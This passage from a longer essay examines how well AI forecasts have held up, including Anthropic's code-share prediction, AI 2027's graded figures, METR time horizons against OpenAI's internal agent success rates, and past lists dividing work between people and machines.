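| November 2026 | Anthropic's | 90% |

If the May and November figures measure the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 20 months after the forecast, rather than the predicted three to six. The forecast was right about the direction, and a rise from a few per cent to 90% in under two years is remarkable, but anyone who had planned staffing around September 2025 would have been about a year early.

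AI's share of lines is also a poor measure of how much human work it has replaced. Suppose a programmer still writes 100 lines a day, while an AI adds 900 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share is 90%, but it has taken over none of the programmer's work. When the twelve-month deadline passed, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) argued that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines by then, but that much of that code was for apps and services that would not have existed without it.

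Greenblatt guessed that having AI write 90% of Anthropic's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive, although a simple calculation might give a factor of ten. Much of the extra code has little value, and coding is only part of the job. If coding takes half of an engineer's week and AI does all of it instantly, the engineer can get at most twice as much done. Amodei has also argued that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code usually needs just as many engineers, or more.

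By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that this made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

### The graded predictions in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional company automates coding in early 2027 and then AI research, and builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of that year. Nobody can check that ending yet, but the story also included figures for 2025.

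In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded those figures in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, it estimated a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Quantity | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (real software faults), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
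| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Higher | Well behind |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The group didn't think this was a good reason to raise the overall figure.

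The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph published with the story contained an error. The 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace shown on a corrected version. Anyone who relied on the original graph would have expected faster growth than occurred, even though the model behind it was nearly right.

Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, such as that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. But some were easy to get right. The group admits, for example, that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it published the story. The group overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which it expected to be three to nine months and which turned out to be two months at most.

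At 0.65 times the forecast pace, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 would become about 35, and automated coding would arrive in early 2028. That error of about a year would be much smaller than the error in the expert panel's forecast for FrontierMath, which AI passed more than four years early.

### Later, earlier, and earlier again

The story's dates were earlier than some of its writers expected. Eli Lifland told the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outdo the best human coders was 2030.

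During 2025, both moved their forecasts later. They built a new forecasting model and lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. In a randomised trial by METR, software developers had taken longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Some news reports made the change sound like a sudden retreat, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which showed that their forecasts had shifted gradually.

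The next revisions moved in the opposite direction. The table shows their median dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

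AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons for the April change. The group switched to METR's new task set, added newly tested models, and shortened its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That last change was a judgement about what an Automated Coder requires. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's new rate, so it may account for more than a third of the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast.

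In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, here the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. With Kokotajlo's figures, uplift is 2 now and must reach 20:

- Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings.
- At five months each, that takes about 21 months and gives May 2028.
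- At 3.5 months each, the rate suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys after an adjustment, it takes about 15 months and gives November 2027.

The August update also raised the estimated pace of events to between 0.7 and 0.9 times the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Part of the rise came from dropping older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been inaccurate.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with AI's own help causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup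 by November. All the forecasters now think that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough at research for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff. They had expected this milestone to come after the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

This is a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to only about 1.24 times the old one, which would have been much less surprising.

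Tadepalli (2026) raises further doubts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Anthropic may also have expanded the computing power it uses for experiments, which would speed up progress without more help from AI. Some outside calculations assume that AI makes each researcher about seven times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. These objections seem to justify a smaller revision than the group made, though probably still towards earlier dates.

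The same forecasters expected too much progress for 2025 and then, if METR is right, too little for late 2026. We can't tell from one overly optimistic forecast which way a group's next forecast will be wrong.

### The State of AI scorecard

The State of AI Report gives a fairer sample than a single famous forecast, which may be famous because it failed. The report's team has made predictions in the same way every year since 2018 and graded them all. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is 48% fully right, or 57% if each partly right forecast counts as half.

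Most of the predictions were of unusual events, so a hit rate near one half isn't a sign of guessing. But the team gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check its calibration. The team also grades its own forecasts, which matters most for the partials. Of the ten forecasts from 2025, two were hits and five were partials, so the score could be from 20% to 70% depending on how much credit the partials get.

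The team finds that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In other misses, the team picked the wrong company for a trend in AI on personal devices and underestimated investment in humanoid robots, which it had expected to fade.

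### Whether adoption was the part that lagged

People often defend an over-optimistic forecast by saying that AI became able to do the work on time but organisations were slow to use it. Part of the record supports this. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't.

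For code, the explanation accounts for only part of the error. In autumn 2025, AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code and perhaps a quarter of the production code elsewhere. Other companies could use much the same models, so the difference probably came from how people used them. But Anthropic's staff had strong reasons to use their own product, and AI still wrote far less than 90% of their code, so the models of September 2025 were probably not yet good enough to reach that share.

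Hinton's mistake about radiology was to treat reading images as the whole job. Slow adoption can't be the main reason his forecast failed, because nearly all radiologists now use AI daily, according to Dans, and the number of jobs didn't fall.

Revenue figures contradict the adoption-lag explanation. *AI 2027* forecast too high a benchmark score and too little revenue for 2025, the opposite of what an adoption lag would produce. The revenue gap then grew. Todd points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Respondents to the 2025 survey also underestimated revenue. The State of AI team did better on products, adoption and company behaviour (75% with half credit) than on research (63%), though the difference could be chance, with only ten forecasts in the first group and sixteen in the second.

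Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since a few programmers who use AI heavily can pay more than millions of people who use it occasionally. AI companies' sales could well beat every forecast while a typical hospital or school changes little. "Adoption lags" is therefore too broad a claim to correct a forecast unless it specifies who is adopting what.

### Incentives and vague wording

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells an AI that writes code, so a forecast that AI will soon write nearly all code also advertises its product. In June 2026, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself and proposed that the world be able to pause development. According to 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, critics called such warnings marketing, or an attempt to have regulators restrain competitors. Ethan Mollick, a business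 professor, replied that AI companies employ salespeople and lawyers, but also researchers and people who sincerely worry about the future.

Incentives don't fully explain these errors, since the AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI and also expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Other people with no product to sell often made larger errors by expecting too little. Todd finds that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and that assuming their six-month forecasts would take six to eighteen months would have worked well. Ignoring them would have been worse. However, Todd worked out this rule after seeing the results, and Anthropic's 90% figure took roughly 14 to 20 months to reach.

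The record is also skewed toward predictions that attract attention. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found mostly overestimates among the predictions it checked, but warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions that others notice. One such prediction put the chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 at 60%. It was off by about nine months, much closer than most expert forecasts on the subject.

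Vague wording lets a forecaster choose the interpretation afterwards. "The code" could mean all the world's code or only Anthropic's, and either merged code or every line generated. The review marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure, but Amodei may well have meant lines. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had progressed roughly as expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast of five or ten years, but it is two to four times the length of a six-month forecast.

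Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. *AI 2027* supports this, because its detailed figures let the group find out which parts of the forecast were too fast. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is harder to learn from. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave the company credit for making a prediction at all, but had to supply a more exact definition before estimating that the prediction had about a 6% chance of coming true. Greenblatt also wished that Anthropic had predicted intermediate steps, which would have shown earlier whether progress was on course.

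## From test scores to work: why a correct forecast can still mislead

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met the goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October, when OpenAI's researchers gave its agents two-to-four-hour tasks, the agents finished only 46% of them without a person stepping in. Someone who heard "intern" and assumed they could hand over an afternoon's work would have had to help or start again more than half the time.

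Both statements can be true because a system can complete some well-defined tasks that take several days, with a person directing it, and still fail at many shorter ones that people describe badly or that depend on information it doesn't have. Most forecasts of AI ability describe what a system can do on a well-chosen set of tasks, while staff and customers see how it performs on their own.

### Tidy tasks and missing context

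METR has listed several ways in which its test tasks are easier than ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes five of them. A program scores every task, so tasks that call for a value judgement are excluded. The AI doesn't have to work with colleagues or against competitors. It rarely has to manage a limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and nothing changes while it works unless the AI changes it. Someone who draws up a hospital rota has none of these advantages. Staff swap shifts and fall ill, there are often too few of them, one gap can close a ward, and no program can tell whether the result is fair.

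METR also scored its tasks for messiness, using 16 features of this kind. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Witkin argues that METR should have treated the low success rate as its main result, because those tasks were the most like real work.

People also work faster on code they already know. Witkin points out that on problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it timed. A task that counts as five hours on METR's scale might therefore take someone who maintains the code between 17 minutes and an hour. At work, the alternative to the AI is usually that person, and much of what they know isn't written down anywhere the AI can read it.

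Witkin concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". One reader replied that it clearly contains some signal, and that critics should write down which results they expect to carry over to other work. The reply seems fair, because Witkin doesn't establish which way the trend is wrong. Witkin suspects that specialists would save proportionally more time on long tasks, which would mean that true growth is slower than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler worries that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would mean that true growth is faster.

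### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

Few organisations have published how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff needed done. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) is the most detailed account so far. The table gives the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human intervention, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

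| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody could mark thousands of research tasks by hand, so for its September report OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts them into successes and failures. It estimated each task's difficulty by how long a person would need, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for November.

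Leaving out uncertain cases can distort a success rate considerably. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can't tell whether 30 of them succeeded. If 32 of the other 70 succeed, the published rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. An AI judge may also miss the same kinds of errors as the AI it judges, and pass work that a researcher would reject.

The phrase "without human intervention" matters too. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If agents had succeeded at 40 of 100 such tasks, they would have done fewer than 20 alone. Both are valid success rates, but a manager deciding how many people to keep on a team needs to know which one is on the slide.

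Agents' average success rate can change when people delegate a different mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If a team delegates only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the total, its average success rate rises from about 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents.

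The bias could also run the other way. As agents improve, people trust them with harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were handing over more high-level tasks than before, so the real gain since March may be larger than the table shows. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in ability. To do that, it would have to give the March and October agents the same tasks, but that would be a benchmark, and benchmark tasks are tidier than real work.

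### The jagged frontier

A person who can write the code that serves a model to millions of users can almost certainly watch a training run and report when something looks wrong. People's skills tend to go together like this, so employers can infer a lot from one piece of good work. AI skills go together much less, and someone reading the job descriptions would find it hard to guess the gap between 79% and 25%.

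People usually call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", after *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, GPT-4 helped management consultants with a range of tasks but made them wrong more often on one that looked no harder.

Models have improved enormously since then, but they are still uneven. In METR's November tests, for example, they did well on checkable tasks and poorly on judgement. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks. The researchers OpenAI interviewed had similar complaints about their agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning plausible but poor output. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights behind the training of GPT-6.2 Astra. For the previous model,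 GPT-6 Astra, they had credited people with the ideas OpenAI asked about. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

So the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly changes from one model to the next, and it doesn't follow the split a manager would probably expect, with routine work for the AI and ideas for people. An average success rate such as 46% also matches almost nobody's experience. Someone who mostly delegates monitoring will see agents succeed four times in five, while a colleague who has them write serving code will see them succeed one time in four, so each could reasonably think the other is exaggerating.

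### Naam's factor of 33

Naam uses OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph badly overstate what AI can do at work. The ratios of 33 and 41 mentioned earlier compare the 80% time horizon that each company's model should have on METR's tasks with the one that the company's own data imply. Naam also estimates that the strongest models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

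Twelve minutes seems absurdly short for agents that finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. But METR's success curve gives a similar answer when applied to the October column of the table above:

- The middle of the 2–4 hour band, on a scale of doublings, is about 2.8 hours. The middle of the 4–8 hour band is one doubling higher, at about 5.7 hours.
- The logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), is −0.16 at 46% and −0.62 at 35%. The steepness b is the difference, about 0.46.
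- A curve through both points crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes.

The two horizons are so far apart because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Much of the failure must therefore come from something other than length, and it affects short tasks too.

For March, the same calculation gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Both would have grown almost fourfold if they had doubled every 3.6 months, the rate on METR's tasks. This fits Naam's further claim that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, at least at 80% success. The calculation is rough because it uses two points for each month, and the later 80% horizon of 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in either band.

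### Three objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections: that the index may be the wrong one, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some tasks are impossible.

Naam uses Epoch's composite index to infer models' time horizons on METR's tasks. If benchmark scores can only rank models, as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues, they can't reliably be converted into hours.

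A ratio of around 30 doesn't depend on the index. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. With a steepness b of 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, the 80% horizon would be about 5.4 hours, or 27 times Naam's 12 minutes. Other plausible values of b give ratios from 12 to 46. The index may well inflate the larger ratios, though, because an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September is hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November, unless the September estimate covers models much stronger than the public ones.

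If Anthropic's models are much better than OpenAI's, OpenAI's data would understate what the best AI can do at work. That could explain the extra factor of four between 33 and 133, but not the ratio of 33 itself, which compares an OpenAI model's expected horizon with OpenAI's own results.

People disagree about whether such a lead exists. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that the company has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) replies that OpenAI's models aren't far behind, so OpenAI should be seeing a large acceleration too. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has risen about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This levelling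 off is weaker evidence against a large acceleration than it seems, because experiments need computing power as well as code.

Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. It calculates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and some of the ratings come from Claude. Nobody can convert this share into a success rate for tasks of a given length, so the objection remains unresolved until Anthropic publishes figures like OpenAI's, as Naam urges.

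Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault that isn't in the code or a result from data that doesn't exist. Test designers try to remove such tasks, but people delegating real work can't. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, the success rates on the possible ones would be 57.5% and about 44%, compared with 46% and 35% in the table. The 80% horizon would then be about 44 minutes, nearly three times as long as before. This is a serious objection, because an 80% target leaves little room for tasks that can't succeed. But it would account for the whole gap only if more than half of the tasks were impossible.

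The unit of time may explain more of the gap than any of these. METR measures time by how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the project, 12 of that researcher's minutes could be anything from 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, judging by how fast METR's own engineers worked. The expected horizon for OpenAI's model was about 6.6 hours, which is 33 times 12 minutes but would be only about 2 to 7 times the converted figure. METR and OpenAI would then have measured much the same ability in different units. This is only a possibility, because the speeds come from a handful of problems in one codebase and we don't know whose working time OpenAI's classifier was estimating.

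Naam's ratio is therefore more useful as a warning to readers than as a refutation of METR. A forecast of a 200-hour horizon on METR's tasks by the end of 2028 could be exactly right. With the same steepness of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 40 hours. If the ratio of 33 still held, the same AI would be 80% reliable at work only on tasks of a little over an hour, and a board that had heard "200 hours" would feel misled.

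### Right once and right every time

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for a lot of work. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. A high score based on one try per task can't supply those data, because it doesn't show whether the AI would succeed at the same task again.

Two AI systems, A and B, might each answer 95 of 100 easy questions correctly on a single try. System A always gets the same five wrong, so asking again changes nothing. System B has a 5% chance of getting any question wrong on any try. If it answers every question five times, it will be right all five times on only about 77 questions.

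Someone who tries System B once will probably see a correct answer and rightly conclude that it can do the task, but also mistakenly assume that it will get it right every time.

Small failure rates add up when a job has several steps. Suppose an AI agent prepares hospital referrals in ten steps: it finds the record, picks out the relevant history, checks the medicines, chooses the clinic and so on. Each step goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and the referral is good only if all ten do. The chance of that is

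0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

or about 82%. A clinic that sends 50 referrals a week would find something wrong in about nine of them. For the whole job to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time, which means cutting the errors per step by a factor of ten.

Real steps are seldom independent. If all the mistakes fall on the same few confusing records, 98% of referrals could be entirely correct. Agents can also catch and fix their own errors. If this agent fixed three-quarters of its mistakes, each step would fail only 0.5% of the time and the whole job would succeed about 95% of the time. Better self-correction can therefore improve results at work far more than single-step scores suggest. The improvement can also come quite suddenly, when a new model starts to check its own work.

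### The cost of checking

Someone has to find the nine bad referrals among the fifty, and that takes time even when nothing is wrong. Say a task takes t hours by hand, the AI succeeds with probability p, and it takes c hours to explain the task and check the result. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, delegating takes c + (1 − p)t hours on average. It saves time only when

c < p × t

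At OpenAI's average of 46%, delegating a three-hour task saves time only if explaining and checking take less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. The limit is 45 minutes at the 25% rate for serving code and about 2 hours 20 minutes at the 79% rate for monitoring. Half-finished attempts are often useful, which makes delegation more attractive than the formula suggests, but mistakes that get past the check make it less attractive.

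AI has improved fastest on tasks where a program can easily check the work. On other tasks, a person has to read it. Even for software, an automatic test may not be enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to its finding that many AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be good enough to merge into the project. A correct forecast of the SWE-bench score could therefore still overstate how many fixes a team could use.

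Mathematics has the same problem on a larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI expects a surge in AI research to create a similar burden, with laboratories spending more time on replication and review.

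### Experienced developers and AI tools

METR's trial with software developers showed that people can badly misjudge how well AI test scores carry over to work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools.

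Outside experts in economics and machine learning forecast that AI would cut the time developers needed per task by nearly 40%, but it increased the time by 19%. The developers themselves expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing the tasks they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The models of early 2025 were already good at programming benchmarks, so the experts had some reason for optimism. But these developers knew their projects extremely well, so the AI had less to add, and the projects had high standards that no automatic test covered. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and had to read the rest before rejecting them. With so few suggestions accepted (a low p) and developers who could do the work quickly themselves (a short t), even a little time spent checking (c) could exceed the expected time saved (p × t).

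The trial was small and covered only one kind of expert, working on projects they already knew. A newcomer to the same project might well have saved time. The trial also tested only the tools available at the time. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR found that more recent models do speed developers up materially, but it could no longer say by how much because the trial's design had stopped working.

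Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to be randomly assigned to work without it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was larger than its raw data showed. Many developers had also begun to run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer showed how much work it had taken.

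The 19% slowdown remains a sound result about experienced developers in early 2025, but it is wrong as a description of AI tools in December 2026, which apparently now speed developers up. Anyone who still quotes it that way is making a no-change forecast. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a useful warning, because nothing about newer tools makes it easier to feel whether an hour of prompting and checking has saved an hour of work. METR is now trying other ways to measure the effect, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

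## Why statements about what people do and what AI does go out of date

Organisations are more likely to explain AI to the public by dividing tasks between AI and people than by giving success rates, which few use. They write, for example, that AI drafts and people decide, or that AI handles data and people handle relationships. These division-of-labour statements treat the division as if it were fixed. Psychologists, economists and engineers have been writing such statements for 75 years, so we can check how the older ones turned out.

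### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to divide air traffic control between people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's list of 11 comparisons. According to the list, people were better at six things: detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from examples to a general rule), and exercising judgement. Machines were better at working with speed and force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

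Opinion on half of the human column has since reversed. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people recruited online from 103 countries about the comparisons. The respondents thought that machines now surpassed people in detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey recorded only opinions, but Sheridan, an engineering professor, agrees in *Automation as alien* that the list is "now well out of date". Induction no longer clearly belongs in the human column either. According to the 1951 report, nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning, the method behind today's AI, infers general patterns from examples.

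Fitts and his colleagues anticipated this. Both columns of their list refer to "present-day machines", and they warned in the report that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Many engineers ignored the qualification and treated the list as "a kind of gospel" (Sheridan, quoted by de Winter and Dodou). Fitts himself called the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. The list was a reasonable description of the situation in 1951, but readers who ignored the date treated it as a forecast.

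### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that well-paid human work would increasingly consist of "expert thinking", or solving problems that no routine covers, and "complex communication", such as persuading and explaining. At the time, computers already decided most mortgage applications, but nobody had programmed one to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl of fruit, and a person was still the best choice for changing a baby's nappy.

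Their best-known example is a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They wrote that the turn involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of ..." behind the driver's behaviour. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quote this passage and point out that Google announced several self-driving Toyotas only six years later. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. Its cars now turn left across traffic in several American cities.

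The sentence about rules may still be literally true, because nobody ever wrote them all down. Engineers instead collected huge amounts of data on how people drive and let computers infer the patterns, as Frey and Osborne explain in their later reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. Levy and Murnane were probably right that writing out the rules would fail, but they assumed it was the only method. Many claims about what AI can't do similarly assume that it would have to use a particular method.

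The sentence looked doubtful as a claim about ability after six years, but it lasted much longer as a guide to employment. Driverless cars still provided only about 0.3% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, so someone who became a taxi driver in 2004 because of the claim about left turns had two decades of work.

Levy and Murnane knew that the boundary would shift, but they expected it to keep moving in the same direction, leaving expert thinking and complex communication to people. That was a good forecast while programmers had to spell out each step. It is much harder to defend now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code and has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Publicity for the book didn't mention that the boundary would move. MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write* reported Levy's view that resourcefulness in non-routine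 tasks is "an irreplaceably human way of being smart".

### Creative and social intelligence

Frey and Osborne used the left turn as a warning, then drew a boundary of their own. They estimated how easily computers could take over 702 occupations and concluded that about 47% of American employment was at risk. They expected three kinds of work to resist automation: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work and work requiring social intelligence. Legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated, they wrote, "while persuading, for instance, will not". Their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* lists creativity and social intelligence as what humans are still good for.

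In 2013, Frey and Osborne "firmly believed" that creative and social tasks would remain safe from automation without a major leap in technology, and they rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as low-risk. They also wrote that a computer would need a very large store of human knowledge and a way to score the results before it could make a subtle joke. Ten years later, after the release of GPT-4 and image generators, they asked whether they had underestimated automation, and wrote that "we now have both" the knowledge and the scoring method.

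They also made mistakes in the opposite direction. Thirteen years after the prediction about truck driving, people still drive nearly all trucks. According to the text of the 2013 paper, much of a software engineer's work might soon be computerisable, but the paper's estimates put the occupation at low risk.

The reappraisal moved the boundary again, to relationships that people build in person, since language models "don't have bodies". Frey and Osborne expected call-centre staff and travel agents to disappear, while doctors who can persuade patients to take their medicine would thrive. This boundary has held so far. They also claimed that language models might already be close to their limit, because training data and money would run short. That claim has not held up, as the time horizon has since grown from minutes to 27 hours.

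According to Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*, Frey still expected the barriers of 2013 to hold "in the absence of major breakthroughs". This condition makes the forecast nearly impossible to score, because if a barrier falls, anyone can defend the forecast by calling the cause a major breakthrough.

### Whether such lists are wrong in kind

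Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that listing what people and machines are each better at is a mistake, even with better predictions. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Such a list assumes that we can give a person's task to a machine and leave everything else as it was. In practice, automation changes what people do, and they have to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would therefore replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?"

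Levy and Murnane compare two official American descriptions of a secretary's job, written about 25 years apart. The older one mentions typing, shorthand and callers, and the newer one mentions training staff, doing research on the internet and learning new office technology. As word processors reduced the typing, secretaries took on new tasks rather than just doing what was left of the old job.

An ambient scribe also changes a doctor's job beyond removing the typing. The doctor now has to notice what a fluent draft has left out, which is a different skill from deciding what to write. The sentence "AI drafts the note and the doctor checks it" therefore describes a new task for the doctor but gives no evidence that doctors are good at it. The 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. It also warned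 that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their manual flying skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, later argued that automation may "expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator".

If skills fade with disuse, statements about what people do well can go out of date, just as statements about AI can. Suppose a hospital states that doctors are better than AI at spotting a rare condition, and then lets AI read every scan first. After five years the statement may be false even if the AI has not improved, because the doctors have had less practice.

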